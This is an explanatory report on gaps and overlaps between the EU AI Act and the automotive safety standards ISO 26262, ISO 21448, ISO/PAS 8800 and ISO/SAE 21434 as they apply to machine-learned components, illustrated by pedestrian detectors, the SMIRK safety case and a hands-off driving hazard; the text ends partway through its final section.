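# Gaps and overlaps when several safety standards govern the same AI component

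## What the standards and laws cover, and what counts as a gap

Many cars, medical scanners, lifts and toys now contain learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than line-by-line programming. The examples might be street photographs with the pedestrians outlined, or scans that radiologists have already read. Learned components can hurt people, so they have to meet safety requirements. They usually have to meet several sets of requirements, because technical committees and legislatures wrote their rules at different times and with different dangers in mind. Each set is called a regime, whether it is a voluntary standard or a law. When several regimes apply to one component, the manufacturer has to fulfil some duties twice, and nobody is responsible for some of the hazards.

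Traditional safety engineering starts from a specification. For an electric brake, engineers require pressure to build within a set number of milliseconds of the pedal signal, split that into smaller requirements for the sensor, the software and the pump, and test each one. Danger then comes mainly from faults, which are departures from the specification, such as a cracked wire or a software bug.

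Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a pedestrian detector, because no engineer knows how to turn "find every pedestrian" into rules about pixels. Engineers instead train a network on examples, which stand in for the specification. If hardly any of the examples show a wheelchair user at dusk, the detector may miss one even when its hardware works and its code is correct, and an investigator will find no fault in either. Often the investigator won't be able to explain the miss either. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* says that people frequently cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision.

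Testing fills only part of the gap, because it estimates a failure rate only for conditions like those tested. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent trials, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000 under those conditions (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). That figure may not hold on a snowy evening if the trials did not include snow or low light.

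### Standards, harmonised standards and law

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, two safety standards for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI work, are voluntary and bind nobody by themselves. A company follows them because a customer's contract requires it, or because it expects a court or regulator to judge it against good practice. A supplier who has signed such a contract owes the work to the customer but not to pedestrians, who are not parties to the contract.

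A law binds the people it covers whether or not they agree to it. The main law here is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which puts most of its duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The definition of deployer in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* excludes personal, non-professional use, so a parent who buys a talking toy has no deployer's duties.

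The Act also covers more than learned components. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's list of system types includes expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand.

Harmonised standards sit between the two. EU product laws tend to state their requirements broadly and leave the detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which write standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must treat the product as meeting the law unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may still prove compliance some other way, usually at greater cost. Under the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption applies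 only to the requirements covered by the standard or the relevant part of it.

Those limits matter now because the standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, the most heavily regulated class that the Act permits. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026 in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month. A firm can therefore have the presumption for its procedures, but no standard yet provides it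 for the accuracy of the detector that those procedures produce.

A firm also cannot simply substitute ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on a similar subject. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard did not fully match the final text of the Act, as adamleonsmith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and it stayed outside the European scheme. A certificate for it may impress a customer, but it creates no legal presumption of conformity with the Act.

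### Five causes of harm

Standards and laws also divide their scope by the cause of harm, which leads to many of the problems. For example, a lift's doors may rely on a camera and a machine-learned model to detect whether anyone is in the way.

A malfunction occurs when a hardware or software fault makes the lift depart from its design, as when a memory chip fails and the door detector wrongly reports an empty doorway. A functional insufficiency is a limit in what the designers specified or in how well the function performs, with nothing broken. For example, the detector might miss a blind passenger's white cane because the engineers trained it on people and luggage. In road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse.

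Misuse occurs when a person causes a problem without intending harm, as when furniture movers tape over the camera because the doors keep reopening on them, then forget to remove the tape. In an attack, the person intends harm, as when an intruder alters the software through the remote maintenance link. Cybersecurity rules address attacks, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements.

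Lastly, the lift might recognise employees' faces and take them to their floors, but fail more often for dark-skinned employees than for their colleagues. This causes no physical injury, but it harms those employees' right not to suffer discrimination. A standard that defines harm as physical injury does not cover this, but the AI Act does because it protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

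A missed cane would not be a malfunction under the car standards, but it may well be one under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives, misclassification and drift (a gradual change in performance) as "failure or malfunctioning", and they include causes outside the product, such as input in a format that nobody foresaw. An engineer who tells a lawyer that there were "no malfunctions" could therefore be right under the car standards but wrong under the Act. The guidelines are only a draft, and the general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), adds that they will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, the broad reading suits the law's purpose better, because if "malfunctioning"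 meant only broken parts, the Act's test for dangerous failures would leave out the most typical way in which a learned component fails.

### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

A gap is a hazard that no applicable regime requires anyone to control, or that each regime excludes on the assumption that another covers it. Suppose a lift has a camera-based detector that misses white canes. One standard covers broken sensors, and another requires tests on every object in the specification. The detector passes both because its camera works and the specification doesn't list canes.

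An overlap exists where two or more regimes impose duties for the same hazard. For example, if a lift law and an AI law both require a written risk assessment of the door detector, the manufacturer must satisfy the reviewers under each law.

That sort of overlap costs money but is mostly harmless. One well-made file can serve both laws, and the AI Act lets companies build its risk and quality management into systems they already run for other product laws. Legislators sometimes also let compliance with one law count under another. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

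Conflicting duties are worse, because extra paperwork cannot resolve them. For example, if the face-recognising lift counts as high-risk, its provider must look for biases that could harm people's safety or rights. To learn whether the system fails more often for one ethnic group, the provider may need to know who belongs to that group, but data protection law generally forbids processing that information. Article 4a of the AI Act now makes a narrow exception. A provider may process such data where strictly necessary and where no other data, including synthetic data, would suffice. It must also keep the data from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a gives deployers of high-risk systems a similar permission but expressly imposes no obligation, so a deployer may be free to ignore a bias that arises only in use.

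The amending Regulation is somewhat inconsistent about how much the AI Act duplicates product laws. According to one recital (a numbered explanation before the articles), the Act complements those laws "without duplicating them", because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. But the Regulation also adds Article 2(13), a procedure for reducing the Act's duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which systems and duties qualify, in delegated acts (binding rules that it adopts under a power in the law). Article 2(13) is a better guide than the recital to what manufacturers face, because the recital describes what the drafters wanted, and the procedure would be unnecessary if no duties were duplicated.

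### The AI Act's route for products

The Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applications. A separate rule for products, Article 6(1), classes a system as high-risk if it meets two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. First, the system must be intended as a "safety component" of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a "third-party conformity assessment" for the product.

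*The first step is to find the product law.* Annex I is an exhaustive list of product laws, including those for lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, cars and aircraft. If none of these laws covers a product, a learned component in it cannot be classified as high-risk by this route, however dangerous the component may be.

*The next question is whether the system is a safety component,* unless it is a regulated product in its own right, as some medical software is. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The July 2026 amendment to Article 3(14) kept both tests and clarified that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The provider states the intended purpose in the instructions,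 technical documentation and sales material, so it has a good deal of control over whether the component meets the first test. It has much less control over the second, which depends on what happens when the component fails or malfunctions.

Another addition, Article 6(1a), excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of things like user assistance, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b), also new, limits this exclusion by providing that systems whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety shall qualify as safety components". The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives an industrial example, in which software that optimises energy use may fall outside the definition if its failure only wastes energy, but software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the plant down falls within it.

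The European Commission's examples from household gas appliances are more instructive. An AI system that tunes combustion for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a wrong setting could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. A system that only learns when the family likes the heating on is not a safety component, because its mistakes lead to a cold room or a higher bill. The draft quotes the definition as it stood before July, but the part about failure has not changed and the new Article 6(1b) supports the same reading, so the examples should still hold.

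In the amended text, the definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, the failure of an optimiser in an unmanned plant could burst a tank and injure no one. Read literally, the text includes this optimiser in the definition, excludes it under Article 6(1a), and does not bring it back under Article 6(1b). A court could avoid that result by holding that a function whose failure could burst a tank is not "non-safety related". Until a court does so, a manufacturer could argue either way.

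*The last condition concerns the assessment of the whole product.* A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the law. For simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer carries it out alone. For others, a notified body takes part. This is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to test, certify or inspect products. The listed product law, not the AI Act, determines which products need a notified body. If that law requires outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference, the new Article 6(1c) excludes the product.

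Some product laws require outside assessment but let a manufacturer avoid it by applying harmonised standards in full. Using this option does not change whether the AI system is high-risk. Under Article 43(3), as reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer may assess its own product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's technical requirements on high-risk systems. EN 18286 does not help meet this condition because it covers the quality management system, which is a separate duty. Unless the missing standards or substitutes arrive in time, manufacturers will be unable to use the self-assessment option.

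A system that meets both conditions is high-risk. The legal consequences differ greatly depending on which half of Annex I lists the product law.

Section A contains eleven laws, covering products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. The AI Act applies directly to these products, in addition to the product law. The provider must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must run a quality management system. The product law's own assessment procedure also covers the AI requirements, so there is only one procedure.

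Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and since July 2026 machinery as well. Almost the only parts of the Act that apply directly to these products are the classification rule, some provisions on testing, and a group of articles that amend the sector laws. The Act's technical requirements take effect only once the Commission writes them into the sector's own rules. A lane-keeping system, which the Commission gives as an example of a safety component, can therefore meet the test for a high-risk system while its provider has none of the Act's technical duties. Whether that leaves a gap depends on what the vehicle rules already require and on how soon and how faithfully the Commission adds the Act's requirements to them.

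The high-risk rules apply to all AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. But a manufacturer that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A boiler controller that first reaches the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without anyone checking its training data against the Act.

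### Four questions for every case

With so many moving parts, it helps to put the same questions to each component, in the same order.

1. Which regimes apply? The answer depends on the product, the country and the date far more than on the algorithm. The same detector may come under Section A in a lift and Section B in a car.
2. Who must control the hazard? A regime that requires "adequate testing" without naming a provider, manufacturer, deployer or supplier to do it has not given the job to anyone.
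3. What evidence does each regime demand? It may be a fault analysis, a test on data from the place of use, or a certificate about the company's procedures, and one of these will not always do the work of another.
4. Which hazard is left over? To find out, go through the five causes of harm and write beside each the party who must deal with it and the evidence that party must produce. A cause with two names beside it is an overlap, and the two parties had better compare notes. A cause with no name beside it is a gap.

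## A missed pedestrian: four car standards for one detector

A woman is crossing a country road in front of a car with a camera-based pedestrian detector. The camera captures her, but the detector reports an empty road and the car does not brake. The recorded data may look the same whatever the cause, because the detector received an image and output no pedestrian. But the cause determines which standard should have prevented the miss, and so which engineers should have been working on the problem.

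ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Carmakers usually divide the work with their suppliers by contract, so "who does it" below describes common practice.

| Cause of the miss | Standard | Work required | Who does it | What is unclear |
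|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips in the memory holding the network's learned values | ISO 26262 | Estimate hardware failure rates and add checks for corrupted memory | Chip and control-unit suppliers, to the carmaker's requirements | Very little |
| The network runs correctly but fails at dusk | ISO 21448, extended by ISO/PAS 8800 | Find the conditions that trigger misses, then improve or restrict the function | Carmaker and detector supplier | How many misses are acceptable |
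| The training data contain no wheelchair users | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Analyse the dataset for omissions and link data requirements to safety requirements | Whoever specifies and collects the data | Who should have asked for the missing images |
| Annotators left some pedestrians unmarked | ISO/PAS 8800, arguably ISO 26262 too | Train annotators, sample their labels and check their tools | Data team, often a subcontractor | Whether a wrong label is a systematic fault or an insufficiency |
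| Someone displays a pattern designed to fool the camera | ISO/SAE 21434 | Analyse threats, rate their feasibility and harm, and choose countermeasures | Cybersecurity teams at the carmaker and suppliers | Who must make the network itself more robust |

### Bit flips, dusk and deliberate patterns

The bit flip is the easiest to assign. ISO 26262 expects engineers to estimate how often random hardware failures occur and to keep the total rate below a limit that depends on the function's ASIL (a grade for how rigorous the safety work must be). Memory that corrects single-bit errors is a common remedy. Engineers can do this work without understanding the network, since a checksum can detect a corrupted file whatever the file contains.

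Dusk is harder because the engineers first have to discover that it is a problem. ISO 21448 organises this search by sorting scenarios into four areas, which Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe from the standard's 2019 forerunner:

- **Known and safe:** the team has tested pedestrians at noon, and the detector finds them.
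- **Known and unsafe:** test drivers have noticed that the detector misses people at dusk.
- **Unknown and unsafe:** the detector would miss a man carrying a mattress, but nobody has thought of trying one.
- **Unknown and safe:** the detector would find someone in a carnival costume, but nobody has checked.

The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. The case of the man with the mattress moves from unknown to known when engineers discover it, and then from unsafe to safe once they fix the problem. The fix could be more training images or a better camera, or the carmaker could switch the function off at dusk and leave the driver to watch for pedestrians.

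Engineers can test the known scenarios one by one, but they can only estimate how many unknown ones remain, usually from how often further driving reveals new ones. If they judge the remaining risk small enough, the carmaker accepts it and the process ends.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) points out that ISO 21448 expressly excludes attacks. Attacks therefore fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which requires a threat analysis. The team lists what an attacker might do, how feasible it is and how much harm it could cause, then decides how to handle each threat. The standard also calls for a written agreement between carmakers and suppliers on who does what.

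In principle, that covers the deliberate pattern. But a pattern on a poster or a jacket needs no access to the car's software or networks, so a cybersecurity team that concentrates on intrusions could easily overlook it. The best countermeasure may be to retrain the detector, which is another team's job. An ordinary jacket might also, by chance, have a print with the same effect. The weakness in the detector would be identical, but the jacket would fall under ISO 21448 and the attacker's pattern under ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers testing the detector cannot tell whether a weakness will be triggered by accident or by an attacker, so the two teams need to share their results.

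### Why ISO 26262 needed a supplement

Engineers knew well before 2024 that ISO 26262 was a poor fit for learned components. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) extended their 2017 analysis by going through every requirement in the standard's part on software. They counted 83 methods, from naming conventions to ways of measuring test coverage, and identified two obstacles: learned components lack a full specification, and reviewers cannot read a neural network as they read code.

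They then estimated how much of the standard's verification (checks such as inspections and walkthroughs) and testing would still apply despite each obstacle. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
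| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector faces both obstacles, and Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination. But a method that fails under either one should also fail under both, so their figures imply that at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. The figures are judgements about whether each method applies, not measurements of how many defects it would catch. Even so, a supplier trying to follow ISO 26262 exactly would have had to skip much of it.

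They first proposed avoiding machine learning where ordinary programming will do. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is precise enough to program with radar or lidar, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is not. If the car only needs to avoid hitting things, the obstacle detector is enough. For functions that need machine learning, they suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that anything over eight feet tall is not a pedestrian, along with written requirements for the training and test data.

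### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Written data requirements are central to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It sets out a lifecycle for datasets much like the one for hardware and software, with safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Other chapters cover safety requirements for AI systems, the tools used to develop them, and what happens after release, including field data, retraining and renewed approval.

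ISO/PAS 8800 is partly wider in scope than ISO 21448, which deals with functions that must perceive their surroundings. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance, but ISO 21448 does not.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example that the British standards body BSI published in January 2025, illustrates the requirements. Developers must link each data requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system and give each test of an AI component a pass or fail criterion. If the system meets its requirements only in some conditions, developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system, which can then add a second sensor or restrict where the function operates.

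ISO/PAS 8800 contains no hazard analysis or risk analysis, because ISO assigns these to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and related standards. It also sets no detailed thresholds for acceptable risk, on the grounds that AI is too varied and changing too fast. Developers must instead build an argument that the risk in their own project is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional. A publicly available specification (PAS) is published quickly to meet market demand, and Henriksson and colleagues note that it must become a full standard within six years or be withdrawn. The deadline for ISO/PAS 8800 is the end of 2030.

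### Is a wrong label a fault?

Suppose annotators labeling evening street photographs fail to mark some people in dark coats, and the network learns to classify such people as background. ISO 26262 defines a systematic fault, roughly, as one that causes failures in a deterministic way and that only a change in process or design can prevent. A wrong label seems to fit this definition, because the trained network misses the same image every time and more careful annotation would have prevented the miss. On this view, labels are like lines of code, and annotators should work under the same kind of graded controls as programmers.

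The argument for calling it an insufficiency is that one wrong label rarely causes a miss by itself. A network trained on a million labels may perform just as well if a thousand of them are wrong, and nobody can reliably trace a miss to a particular label. Engineers can only measure the detector's overall performance, which is how they handle other limits of perception under ISO 21448.

Hawkins takes the second approach in practice. The BSI example covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware failures and systematic faults "in the execution platform" to other work, yet it includes labelling. The requirements it reproduces from ISO/PAS 8800 also refer to ISO 26262 for "classic systematic faults", which leaves the treatment of other systematic faults open to dispute.

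The cause of the wrong label matters. If a bug in the annotation software shifts every box to the left, the fault is in a tool, and ISO 26262 already has rules on confidence in software tools. If the instructions never told annotators to mark wheelchair users, the specification was insufficient. The disputed case is scattered mistakes by annotators.

Measuring performance is not enough to catch labelling errors, because the test images need labels too. If the same annotators left pedestrians in dark coats unmarked in the test set, the scoring software would count missing them as correct and give the detector an excellent score. Manufacturers should therefore control the labelling process whatever they call the error, and their contracts should say who checks the labels. Otherwise the subcontractor can call bad labels a performance problem for the carmaker to fix, while the carmaker calls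 them a quality problem for the subcontractor.

### The evidence in the BSI example

The BSI example concerns a detector for stop signs, but a pedestrian detector would need most of the same evidence. The example begins with a limit on how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers use this limit and the vehicle's braking performance to derive requirements for the detector. It must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. The requirements also limit false detections.

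These become a single target for the machine-learning team, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how closely its boxes fit the signs. Hawkins requires a justification that a detector with this score also meets the original requirements. This is important because a composite score can be high even when one of its parts is weak.

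A detector that misses 5 per cent of frames may miss far fewer than 5 per cent of signs. If a car gets ten frames of a sign and the misses are independent, it will miss all ten about once in ten trillion signs. But fog that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so the misses are not independent and the real rate of missed signs could be far higher.

The developers must therefore show that the score holds across different levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. People who did not work on the detector must build the final test set, and they add extreme cases and combinations that human drivers find difficult. In the example, the chosen model's score stays at 0.90 until the simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used.

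One of the data requirements calls for images of every viable combination of the listed conditions. There are 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. One image of each for all 43 classes of sign would take about 74,000 images, but the dataset has only about 52,000. Hawkins makes up shortages with synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, so the evidence for bad weather depends partly on how realistic those images are.

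This would be even harder for pedestrians. A developer can check whether the data is missing any type of road sign because British regulations list them all, but no regulation lists every kind of pedestrian.

### SMIRK: a published safety case

Borg and colleagues did the equivalent work for pedestrians and published all of it. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built for a driving simulator. Its developers wrote a safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also relies on safety cases. The SMIRK developers followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence.

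SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is under four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network, part of what the team calls the safety cage, checks whether the image resembles the training data and rejects it if not.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
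5. If the system is still confident enough, it brakes at full power.

Each of the first four steps can stop the car from braking, and no later step can reverse that decision. This design helps prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged that ghost braking could be fatal. They also considered it harder for a driver to control than a missed detection, because the driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking but could still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed.

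An independent group tested the component on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used. The results show what the safety cage costs.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
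| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK meets the limit on false detections only with the cage, but the cage raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the result in the last row of the table fails the written requirement. That requirement is that 99 per cent of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1 per cent to fail. The measured failure rate was 2.3 per cent, which passed the test only because the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent.

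The misses are also spread very unevenly across the only three human figures in the final test set: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. By the paper's own counts, about 92 per cent of the misses added by the cage involve the construction worker, although the paper treats children as the most troublesome group. Within 50 metres, SMIRK misses him in roughly 8 per cent of images, above the 7 per cent limit that the test set meets as a whole. The cage probably rejected him as unfamiliar because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. SMIRK must also meet a separate requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

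Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, whatever later images show. The cage, which the team added to guard against one hazard, can therefore cause the other, and it does so for people who work on roads.

The simulated drives went better. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations, and SMIRK braked in all of them, including four with the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away and SMIRK hit them at almost 58 kilometres per hour, having barely slowed down. This counts as a pass because the requirement was only to start braking. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample, the rule of thumb from the previous section would only show that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 12 per cent of cases.

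The paper reports many other limits. SMIRK handles one upright pedestrian at a time, on a rural road without other traffic, in clear daylight and at up to 70 kilometres per hour. It is not designed to detect anyone sitting or lying on the road. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and the only objects for testing ghost braking are basic shapes such as cones and cubes. The paper gives security a low priority because ISO 21448 excludes it, which is how two standards can both leave a hazard uncovered. It also says that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

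The industrial partners were so worried about liability that they did not want their names attached to anything that might suggest it, so the team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what. That may have been the only way to publish, but readers of the most open safety case of its kind cannot see who was responsible for each part.

### Who decides how many misses are acceptable?

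SMIRK's target of 93 per cent came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, and the team then checked it in simulation. The BSI example starts with a limit for the whole vehicle, but it does not state that limit or show the arithmetic that leads from it to 95 per cent of frames.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standards share this weakness. It describes the safety work behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. But ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this, and ISO 26262 is poorly suited to components that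 will always make some errors.

The criticism fits the text of ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. The criticism applies less to systems like SMIRK, where a driver is supposed to be watching. Werling and colleagues accept that for such systems a carmaker can set a tolerable failure rate for the whole vehicle and check on the road that the vehicle meets it. Without an attentive driver, the tolerable rate is too low to check that way.

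Their alternative begins with a simple formula for each dangerous scenario:

*injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × probability that the system fails × probability of a collision if it fails × probability of injury in a collision*

In an illustration with simplified numbers, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. If the system fails to react, it always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the carmaker allows one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail in only five of every ten million encounters. Showing this by direct testing would take about two million encounters without a failure.

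Using several sensors and testing each one separately avoids this problem. Suppose a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian, and that in 1,000 encounters the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. After allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues calculate that the combined system would fail about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate.

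That saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If one encounter in 1,000 involves spray that blinds two sensors at once, the system will fail at least that often, and the estimate will be about 90 times too optimistic. Shared labelling errors could also make sensors fail together. The paper's example uses different types of sensor and trains their networks on separate datasets, and its full method models conditions that affect several sensors together. But engineers still have to identify those conditions, so the method does not eliminate the unknown and unsafe scenarios of ISO 21448.

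A joint safety case answers much of the criticism. It supplies the missing calculation, and it analyses dangerous behaviour, such as failing to brake, before asking whether a bug, a bit flip or a poor detector caused it. That makes it harder for two teams to both miss a hazard. It also allows solutions that no component team could adopt alone. In the blocked-lane example, the first simulation gives a rate of severe injury about seven times the total for human drivers. The engineers solve this by limiting how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane, without changing the detector.

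Some problems remain because the joint case still has to satisfy the separate standards. Werling and colleagues have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a software bug, so they rely on the development methods in ISO 26262 for that part. ISO 26262 allows less rigorous work on redundant sensors only if each sensor meets the safety requirement on its own, which a detector that sometimes misses people cannot do. The current ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the ASIL, so it gives no guidance on how much more work a more dangerous function needs.

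There is also little evidence that the approach works in practice. The paper, one of whose authors works for BMW, reports that the system performs as expected on the road but gives no figures.

The joint case also leaves out attacks, since its stated scope is hardware and software faults, performance limits and insufficient specifications. A carmaker could add a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 but could not simply put the result into the formula. Fleet data can show how often a vehicle blocks a lane, but not how often someone will try to fool a camera. An attacker can also look for a pattern that defeats two sensors at once.

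## Hands-off driving: a component rated not safety-relevant that can still cause harm

Hands-off driving features steer a car and control its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. They are Level 2 on the industry's usual 0-to-5 scale of automation, so the driver remains responsible for driving. Engineers design such a feature for certain roads, often motorways with clear lane markings, and its software has to establish that the car is on one of these roads before making the feature available.

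*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when that software is wrong. A car is on a motorway-like road close to a real motorway. A learned perception component wrongly locates it on the motorway, so the feature offers to steer and the driver accepts. The car then calculates a bad path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or object, although nothing in the car has broken.

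The four engineers, all at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed this error under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They rated it QM under ISO 26262, meaning it needs only ordinary quality management, but under ISO 21448 they found a hazard that needs more work. A company that uses the ISO 26262 grade to decide which components to analyse for safety would skip this one.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

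Engineers describe a hazard and a driving situation, score the combination on three scales, and look up the result in a table.

| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
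| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone, not how often the component fails. The guidance in ISO 26262 puts E2 below 1 per cent of driving time, E3 between 1 and 10 per cent, and E4 above that. For controllability, C1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could usually avoid the harm, and C2 means at least 90 per cent.

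| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

A shortcut is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A hazard that scores zero on any scale gets no ASIL.

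The hazard in the Qualcomm example scores S2 and C2, so its grade depends entirely on exposure:

- At E2 the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which gives QM.
- At E3 the total is 7, which gives ASIL A.
- At E4 the total is 8, which gives ASIL B.

A potentially fatal hazard can still be rated QM, since S3, E1 and C2 also add up to 6. A low grade only reflects a situation that is rarer or easier to control. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, points out in a 2018 analysis of automated lane centring that it does not make the hazard any less severe.

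### Two analyses of the same error

ISO 26262 can apply to this error even though nothing breaks. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent", and the feature was not meant to start on the wrong road.

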